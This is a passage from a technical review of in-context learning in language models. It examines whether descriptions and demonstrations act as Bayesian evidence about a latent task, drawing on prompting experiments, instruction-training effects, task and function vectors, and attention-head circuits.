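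Each prompt had 16 demonstrations and neutral labels. GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both labelled texts by sentiment much more often than by topic, length or punctuation. On questions about pairs of texts, GPT-3 tended to use superficial rules, such as whether the two texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the rule that the dataset's creators intended. In Bayesian terms, the two models had different priors. Instruction training may not be the only cause, because their pretraining data also differed.

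Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less standard rule in each pair. The table shows the share of test answers that followed that rule, averaged over rules and datasets.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Description of the intended rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Label words that name the rule's categories | 62.5% | 54.9% |
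| Eight of the 16 demonstrations fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| An explanation after each demonstration | 61.2% | 64.3% |

A description had almost no effect on GPT-3, even though the demonstrations left the choice entirely open. A description should matter most in that situation, so the result counts against the assumption for that base model. The description had a large effect on text-davinci-002, slightly larger than that of eight unambiguous demonstrations.

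Given those eight demonstrations, text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule only about half the time, though they should have been decisive. If the writer of the prompt mislabelled one example in ten, each demonstration would favour the intended rule by a factor of 9, and all eight together would favour it by a factor of about 43 million.

The effect of a description varied between rules much more than the averages show. When the intended rule was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, a description raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 70.7%. When the rule was whether the two texts shared words, the description lowered the score slightly, from 39.2% to 35.4%. The model may have been unable to check for shared words reliably, so it could have identified the rule and still failed to apply it. That explanation doesn't work for simple features such as final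 punctuation, where text-davinci-002 kept sorting reviews by sentiment despite both instructions and unambiguous examples.

### When the description and the demonstrations disagree

Tong and colleagues used a misleading symbol as a short instruction that conflicted directly with the examples. They gave Qwen3-235B examples of three-digit addition in which the outputs were always correct sums. One version had a plus sign between the numbers, another had a multiplication sign throughout, and the third had a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random for each example.

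Tong and colleagues measured how much the log probability of each digit of the correct answer changed as they added up to 50 demonstrations. With plus signs, the log probability hardly changed. With multiplication signs throughout, it changed a lot at first and then settled, which they interpret as the demonstrations identifying the task as addition. With random signs, it kept changing sharply even after many demonstrations.

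This matches their theory, in which one repeated misleading instruction has a fixed effect that demonstrations can outweigh, while a new misleading instruction in every example adds a further effect each time. But the test used a single query, and a probability can stop changing without being high. Also, not every Bayesian reasoner would predict the jumps, because one that considered the rule "always add, and ignore the sign" would find that all the random-sign examples supported it.

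Krishna Kumar's inverted-label experiment paired an ordinary sentiment instruction with eight demonstrations whose labels were inverted, and the model's answers on film reviews split almost evenly between following the instruction and following the demonstrations. The usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" also favored the instruction, so the even split understates the strength of the demonstrations.

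Misleading instructions made little difference to GPT-3 when the prompt contained 16 demonstrations, which suggests the same thing. Demonstrations seem to have more influence relative to a contrary description as their number grows, and neither automatically takes priority. This is broadly what we would expect under the assumption, but it doesn't establish that models weigh the two correctly, because none of these experiments measured how much evidence a given description should count for.

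### What instruction training does to the formula

The results for GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 differ so much that it matters which kind of model a theory describes. The formula is still valid after instruction training, but its probabilities no longer mean the same thing.

A common training method rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If P₀ is the original model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

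P(y | c) ∝ P₀(y | c) × exp(r(c, y) / β)

Suppose the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.4, the reward is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and β is 0.5. The factor for "positive" is e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the probability of "positive" to 0.92. With β at 0.1, the probability would be practically 1. The prompt contains no more evidence than before, so the increase comes from the reward, not from a better estimate of how the text would continue.

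The theorems about hidden tasks apply only to P₀, if they apply at all. The reward term can depend on the prompt in any way that instruction training encourages, so demonstrations may gain or lose influence depending on the prompts and rewards used. The success or failure of Bayesian predictions in an instruction-trained model is therefore weak evidence about whether the theory holds for base models.

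Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, add another complication. If z is the reasoning, the probability of the final answer is

P(y | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(y | c, z), summed over all possible z

Comparing the probabilities of two label words directly after the prompt no longer measures which answer the model would give, because it leaves out z. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained it with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic. In the first stage, they set the penalty weight to only 0.001 and replaced the starting point with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Such training allows a model to drift far from the distribution of its original text.

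### Learning from examples after instruction training

Google's Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction training, so comparing the two models helps isolate the effect of that training. In the flipped-label experiments of Wei and colleagues, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, whereas base PaLM could. But instruction training helped when the labels were meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar", and the smallest Flan-PaLM nearly matched a PaLM model almost eight times its size.

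Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction training strengthens the ability to learn new input-label pairings, but strengthens reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings more. This greater reliance isn't inevitable, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-trained and followed the flipped labels more than PaLM did. The content of the training probably matters more than whether a model was instruction-trained at all. Flan-PaLM's training tasks used natural-language labels, so relying on their meaning usually helped.

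*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. Symbol tuning is further training on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which input. Instruction training had weakened the models' ability to follow flipped labels, and symbol tuning restored it, although the symbol-tuning data included no flipped labels. On some datasets, the symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels much more often than chance, while the instruction-trained models did so on none.

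Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish two kinds of prompts, which helps to explain the mixed results. Some prompts elicit an ability the model already has, such as answering a mathematics problem. Others require *in-context steerability*, which means the model must change its predictions to fit new information, such as one person's opinions. They compared the base and instruction-trained versions of three models (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B). For the instruction-trained versions, they reported results from whichever of three prompt formats worked best.

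On steerability tasks, instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction-trained models are trained for. On general ability tasks, instruction training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

Instruction training damaged the probabilities more than the accuracy. One task was to predict a person's answers to a values survey from their earlier answers. Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before instruction training and 40.4% after it, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Taking natural logarithms, the typical probability of the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The instruction-trained model was far too confident when it was wrong.

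We would expect this overconfidence from the reward formula, though Sorensen and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest it could come from strong priors that demonstrations can't easily override, too much training on tasks with one right answer, or overfitting to particular benchmarks.

Their remedy is to train a base model on a task description followed by many examples in random order, scoring only its predictions of the outputs. They leave out the description in a fifth of cases. As Bayesian theories assume, one process generates all the examples in this training text, and their order carries no information. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, though accuracy mostly stayed the same. Further training can evidently restore calibrated use of examples, so ordinary instruction-trained models lose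 this ability because of how developers train them.

### Whether demonstrations still help

Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" DeepSeek-R1's performance. They recommend describing the problem directly and stating the output format. The remark appears in a list of limitations, without figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was or on which tasks.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a milder version of the same result. In most settings, strong models did no better with eight worked examples of reasoning than with none, and sometimes did worse. Changing the number of examples rarely helped. The paper concludes that the examples mainly show the output format, much as they did for GPT-3 on LAMBADA.

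*TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared text classification prompts that had no demonstrations with prompts that had four. With four demonstrations, GPT-5.2's scores typically improved by 1 to 3%. For example, its score on AG News with step-by-step reasoning rose from 86.69 to 88.06. Its gains were closer to 4% on two more subjective tasks, one of them about sarcasm. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, often gained more than 10%, but it lost 4.27% on a task that involved sorting questions by type.

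Small gains for a strong model fit the prediction that demonstrations add little when the description already specifies the task. A simpler explanation is that a model close to the highest achievable score has little left to gain. The larger gains on subjective tasks somewhat support the first explanation, because it is harder to describe in a sentence what the annotators counted as sarcasm.

Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, found that demonstrations produced large gains for DeepSeek-R1, although its developers advise against using them. They had DeepSeek-R1 and two OpenAI models sort Amazon reviews into five classes, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive", with up to 50 demonstrations.

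| Demonstrations | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 68.8% | 71.1% |
| 10 | 79.7% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 84.4% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| 30 | 91.3% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| 40 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 79.7% |
| 50 | 82.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% |

All three models did better with 20 or more demonstrations than with none. The instruction already listed the five classes, so the demonstrations must have added something else, probably information about the boundaries between neighbouring classes. GPT-4o labelled 39 of the 339 strongly positive reviews as "positive" and never made the opposite mistake. The annotators drew the line between "positive" and "strongly positive" by convention, which examples can convey but class names alone can't.

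This may also reconcile Huang and Wang's results with the advice of Guo and colleagues. A mathematics problem determines its own answer, so examples of other problems give little information about the task and may disrupt a way of reasoning the model learned in training. The model has more to find out about the task when it must answer on a five-point scale.

The individual peaks are less reliable than the general rise. Huang and Wang used one set of demonstrations of each size and tested on about 550 reviews. Chance variation in the test reviews could move a score by roughly three percentage points in either direction. DeepSeek-R1's drop from 91.3% to 82.6% between 30 and 50 demonstrations is larger than that, so it may come from the particular examples in each set. For a Bayesian with the right model of the task, more examples should not reduce accuracy on average, but an unlucky set can.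 Repeating the test with many sets of each size would show whether long lists of examples harm these models.

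## Evidence from inside the network

In the Bayesian theories, demonstrations affect the answer to a query only through the latent task. If a trained network represents the latent task internally, researchers should be able to copy that representation from a run with demonstrations into a run without them and get the network to perform the same task. This works for simple tasks. It is less clear whether the copied representation is a latent task in the sense the theories need, with a probability for each alternative.

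### Heads, activations and interventions

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call these intermediate numbers *activations*. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. A head takes a weighted average of information from the current token and those before it, then adds the result to the current token's vector. After the final layer, the last token's vector determines the next-token probabilities.

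To *ablate* a head, researchers replace its output with zero or an average and measure how much the answer changes. *Patching* means recording an activation in one run and inserting it at the same place in another. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the activation carried relevant information. Both methods change the computation, so they give causal evidence rather than just a correlation between an activation and a task.

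### How researchers extract a task

The simplest version comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave a model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's vector with the recorded one. Because the dummy query was a different word, the recorded vector could not just contain the answer to the real query. Across 18 tasks and seven models with up to 30 billion weights, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning with the recorded vector, compared with 10–20% without it.

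Hendel and colleagues also tested the model with a vector that conflicted with the demonstrations. When the demonstrations were of naming the last item in a list and the vector was for naming the first, the model named the first item 78% of the time. The demonstrations were still in the prompt, so the later layers must have relied mostly on the vector.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads responsible. They built what they call a function vector in five steps:

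1. For every head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that the pairs follow no rule. Run the model on these prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from step 1.
3. Measure how much each replacement raises the probability of the correct answer. Repeat this for many tasks and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
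4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.
5. Add the vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network, in a run without demonstrations, and count how often the model does the task.

Ten heads were enough for GPT-J, which has 448. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | No demonstrations | With the vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With the vector |
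|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so these figures are shares of the queries it could already answer that way. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [query word] it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than supplying the answer itself.

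Shuffling keeps the same inputs, outputs and format, so a head can pass the test in step 3 only if the head's own output depends on which output goes with which input. This supports the assumption that the model uses the pairing, with quite different evidence from that of the label experiments.

### When one vector is not enough

The original tasks were short and mostly needed a single word. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tried a simpler kind of function vector, the average activation with demonstrations minus the average without, on 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Putting verbs in the past tense worked 82–98% of the time and reversing the letters of a word 3–39%. Naming the category a word belongs to worked 8.5% of the time in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 90.2% in that of Gemma-2-9B, so the kind of task was a poor guide. (These are the best results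 over many layers and strengths, which flatters them.)

The model's accuracy with neither demonstrations nor vector was a better predictor of the vector's success, with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.87 in every model. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones. The correlation alone can't establish that, but it fits task recognition better than task learning.

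Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a reason for some failures. They conjecture that an inserted vector acts like one demonstration, made by adding the original ones together with certain weights. In the linear model used for the gradient-descent account, a single demonstration (x, y) gives the query q the prediction

ŷ ∝ y (x · q)

Every query then gets a multiple of the same y. Suppose the task is to swap two items, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). With two separate demonstrations, the prediction for a query q is b(a · q) + a(b · q), which is correct for both items. Adding the demonstrations together gives x = (1, 1) and y = (1, 1), and the prediction is (1, 1) whichever item is the query. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on two-way mappings like this and confirmed it in real language models.

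But antonym tasks also map words in both directions, and vectors for them work well. This is plausibly because the model already has a way of finding opposites, so the vector only has to select it rather than encode the mapping.

A fixed vector also misses part of what demonstrations do to a head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity:

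u = w u′ + b

An attention head's output with demonstrations is u = wu′ + b, where u′ is its output if it could not attend to the demonstrations, w is the share of its attention that stays on other tokens, and b is the part of the output that comes from the demonstrations. If these were single numbers, with w = 0.7, b = 6 and u′ = 10, then u would be 13, so the demonstrations would raise the output by 3. For another query with the same w and b but u′ = 20, u would also be 20, so the demonstrations would not change the output. A vector that always adds 3 would therefore be wrong for the second query.

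Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over examples and applied both to prompts without demonstrations. On simple word tasks, this method roughly matched or beat the best fixed vectors. On tasks that need several steps of reasoning about the input, where fixed vectors failed, it recovered more of the benefit of demonstrations.

Numeric tasks are useful because the latent task is known exactly. In linear regression, for example, it is the list of weights. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the small transformers that Garg and colleagues had trained on such functions. They blocked in-context learning by making the prompts longer than any in training, and existing vector methods did not restore it. They got better results by learning a separate weight for every attention head, but a vector trained to reduce error may contain more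 than the network's own summary of the task.

The format of the prompt also matters. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions) when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

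One test used the query "salty" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French. The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Opiełka and colleagues found other heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. Vectors built from those heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, but generally had weaker effects when the source and test prompts had the same format.

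Nadaf's vectors, by contrast, worked almost as well when moved between differently worded prompts, perhaps because those prompts all asked for the same kind of answer. A Bayesian could reasonably count the format as part of the task, since a bracket and a word are different outputs, but the latent task would then be much more specific than "antonyms".

### Task vectors and probabilities

A vector that causes a model to do a task is compatible with a latent task. But it does not show that the model represents a probability distribution over tasks, because a network that selected one task and discarded the rest could produce the same results.

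The usual method is also poorly suited to finding such a distribution, because a posterior depends on the particular demonstrations in a prompt, and averaging over many prompts removes that variation. Todd and colleagues also built their vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, and on those prompts a Bayesian reasoner would tend to be nearly certain of the task.

Mixing task vectors is not the same as averaging predictions either. Suppose task A puts a score of 4 on the answer "yes" and task B a score of −4, and the network turns a score z into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. If A has a posterior probability of 0.8, the posterior predictive is

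0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.789

Mixing the scores in the same proportions gives 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.917. Evidence for a distribution over tasks would have to include an internal quantity that follows the posterior as demonstrations accumulate and, when researchers change it, changes the predictions by the right amount.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that language models can do several in-context tasks in superposition, which counts against the assumption that each prompt is governed by a single task. Prompts that mix tasks unevenly would test this assumption more sharply. Suppose a prompt contains twenty demonstrations of one task and ten of another, and each demonstration favours its own task by a factor of 9. A reasoner who assumed a single task would favour the first by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. A model that gave the first task's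 answer a probability of two thirds would instead be following the proportions in the prompt.

### Descriptions and demonstrations compared

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, by Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), is the most direct test of whether a description and a set of demonstrations produce the same internal representation. Davidson and colleagues extended the function-vector method to instructions. For each of 50 tasks, they had a large Llama model write many instructions and used the five that worked best. In place of shuffled demonstrations, they used uninformative text of similar length and probability: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks.

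The main experiments used the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with some tests on smaller, older and differently trained models. Adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gained much less, partly because the standard layer for adding the vector was a poor choice for that model.

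Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 most influential attention heads for task descriptions and the 20 most influential for demonstrations. The two sets shared seven heads in each of the two 3B models and four in each of the two 8B models, whereas two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. In the shared heads, the activations from descriptions and demonstrations became more similar in later layers. The heads selected for descriptions also had smaller individual effects than those selected for demonstrations, which suggests that the network spreads information from descriptions over more components.

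Davidson and colleagues then built one vector from the heads selected with instructions, using activations recorded with demonstrations, and another from the heads selected with demonstrations, using activations recorded with instructions. Both did worse than the matched vectors, but the first usually lost less. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to carry some information from demonstrations as well, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. Vectors from two control sets, one of unrelated heads and one of the least influential heads, did no better than adding no vector.

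Adding both vectors at once generally worked better than adding either alone, though the base 8B model was again an exception. The gain seems to come partly from combining two sources of information, but part of it came from the stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

Instruction training made a large difference to instruction vectors but little to demonstration vectors. The OLMo-2 developers released models from several stages of training. Training on worked examples made the instruction vectors more effective, as did the later training on preferences, but the final stage of reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Instruction vectors from instruction-trained models also worked almost as well in three of the corresponding base models. A base model can apparently carry out the later part of the computation but is bad at getting to it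 from an instruction, which may help explain why a description had so little effect on the original GPT-3.

These results are evidence against the idea that both kinds of prompt produce the same internal representation. They are weaker evidence against the assumption that descriptions and demonstrations are evidence about the same latent task, because processing through different heads could still converge. The method may also select different heads simply because the comparison texts differed. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the possible answers, whereas a Wikipedia passage shows neither. Function vectors change with format even among demonstrations, so some difference between descriptions and demonstrations was already likely. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses.

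### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads that perform each. Every word in the vocabulary has an output vector, and a word's score depends on how far the final activation points in that vector's direction. The vectors for the label words span a small subspace, which for two labels is a plane.

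A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this subspace. Its learning score is how much of that part points towards the correct label and away from the others. Suppose the correct and incorrect labels lie along two perpendicular axes. A head that outputs (3, 3) raises both labels equally, so its recognition score is 4.2 and its learning score is 0. A head that outputs (1, −1) scores 1.4 on both, which is the highest possible learning score for an output of that length.

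Yang and colleagues tested six models of 3 to 34 billion weights on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations. In Llama3-8B, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that used one of the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of answers that used a prompt label by only about 10%, so the model usually still chose one of the labels, but often the wrong one.

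Yang and colleagues got a matching result when they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no usable mapping to learn. Ablating the learning heads then hardly affected performance, while ablating the recognition heads still greatly reduced it.

The separation is convincing, but the names are too strong for what the scores measure. "Recognition" means raising the probability of the right set of label words. A model could do this by copying labels from earlier in the prompt, without identifying the task as sentiment analysis. Many of the recognition heads are *induction heads*, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the token that followed.

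The learning score has the opposite problem, because a head can score highly without using the demonstrations. For example, a head that classifies sentiment from what the model learned in training will push the output towards "positive" after a good review. The top learning heads attend mainly to the query, as such a head would. Some of them may therefore be applying a stored rule, which is recognition as the Bayesian theories define it.

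### A circuit for invented labels

Invented labels remove most of this ambiguity, because training can't have taught a model that "foo" means a pleasant evening. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) up to twelve short sentences of two classes, each followed by an arrow and a label such as "foo" or "bar". They patched activations between prompts that differed in one sentence or label, and traced these steps:

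1. **Storing.** The activation at each label token identifies the label. About twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it, for example that it was a complaint.
2. **Checking for repeats.** Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If one has, a signal at the end of the prompt allows the lookup to go ahead.
3. **Classifying the query.** Other heads write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow. In Qwen3-4B, two heads do much of this.
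4. **Looking up.** About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match.
5. **Correcting for order.** About two dozen heads lower the score of the most recent label, because the lookup favours recent demonstrations.

Gao and Gao measured effects on the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They used natural logs, so one unit is a factor of about 2.7 in the ratio of the two probabilities. In one test, replacing a sentence with one of the other class shifted the margin by 2.87, while replacing it with one of the same class and length shifted it by only 0.08. Ablating twenty lookup heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74, although no single lookup head was necessary. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

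The share of a head's attention that goes to matching labels follows from the ordinary attention calculation:

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + B)

N is the number of demonstrations, n is the number that match the query's class, L is how much higher a match scores, and B is the weight of all the other tokens. With N = 12, n = 6, L = 2 and B = 20, about 63% of the attention goes to the matching labels and 9% to the other labels. With suitable constants, the formula fitted 127 of the 140 relevant heads in Qwen3-4B to within 0.1. It then overestimated attention to matching labels in prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where adding matches mostly spread the same amount of attention over more labels.

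These steps produce the label by something like a vote among the demonstrations whose class matches the query's. None of them computes a probability for each possible labelling rule, but the vote can still agree with a Bayesian prediction. Gao and Gao also find no step that resembles a gradient update, although the lookup uses much the same arithmetic as the gradient-descent account.

Consistent with the check for repeats, the model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, against 60–80% with two and 96% with six. A Bayesian reasoner who was certain that the labels were consistent would need only one clear example of each class. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch and found that the check developed only if repetition in the training data was a sign that the labels could be trusted, that is, if the answer was unpredictable whenever no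 label repeated. All four networks that learned the task under those conditions developed the check.

The models could only attach new labels to categories they already represented. They failed on rules about the third letter of a word, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the label tokens by hand, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The pairing of label and category is new and comes from the prompt, so this is a limited kind of task learning, consistent with the idea that new tasks are made from known parts.

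With ordinary label words, the demonstrations can again conflict with the words' usual meanings. Qwen3-4B's margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations supported was 5.40 with normal labels and 0.35 with flipped ones. Half the sum of these, 2.87, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that follows the meaning of the words. Any pair of margins can be split this way, so the split doesn't test whether the model follows Bayes' rule, which would add the two parts as likelihood and prior on a logarithmic scale.

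In the Qwen3 family, the margin with flipped labels rose from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 at 8 billion, as the demonstrations' contribution grew faster than the words' contribution. This supports the link Wei and colleagues drew between model size and flipped labels, without the change of developer that confounded their comparison. Instruction training multiplied both contributions by about 2.5, so their ratio stayed nearly the same.

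Even with the correcting heads active, reordering the demonstrations moved the margin by more than one unit on half the prompts. The correction removes the average preference for recent labels but leaves a good deal of order-dependence, some of which may come from positional encoding. The three models also differ in detail. When no label repeated, Llama-3.2-3B still answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. The account covers only two-class tasks with short sentences and no task descriptions.

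### Representing a structure and using it

Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, studied this by assigning fruits to the points of a hidden grid. They gave a model a long random walk across the grid, such as "apple, lime, fig", in which each fruit was next to the previous one. The prompt then gave pairs of fruits two steps apart in one direction and asked the model to complete another such pair. A full demonstration was an entire solved problem on the same kind of grid, with the fruits in different places.

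Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, which went up to 32. Matsutani and colleagues trained *probes*, simple linear functions of the activations, to identify which fruits were neighbours. The probes did equally well with any number of demonstrations, including none, so the model had built the map either way. But the map's location in the activations changed, because a probe trained on activations with demonstrations could not recover the map from activations without them.

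They then removed the map from the activations and compared the damage with that from removing an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage from removing the map was greater with demonstrations than without, so the model relied more on the map when it had seen solved problems. In most formal accounts, demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the task. Here they also seem to affect whether the model uses what it has already worked out, while the posterior predictive assumes that it does. The models in *BayesBench* had a similar gap between identifying a user's type and predicting that user's ratings.

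Nadaf found the opposite gap in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. A function vector made the model do the task, although a standard readout of the unaltered activations could not recover the right answer in any layer. More flexible readouts recovered it in five of these cases. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a latent task, and a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses one.

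Greater use of the map explains only part of the improvement. Matsutani and colleagues note that the models also learned shortcuts from the demonstrations, such as ruling out some candidate fruits.
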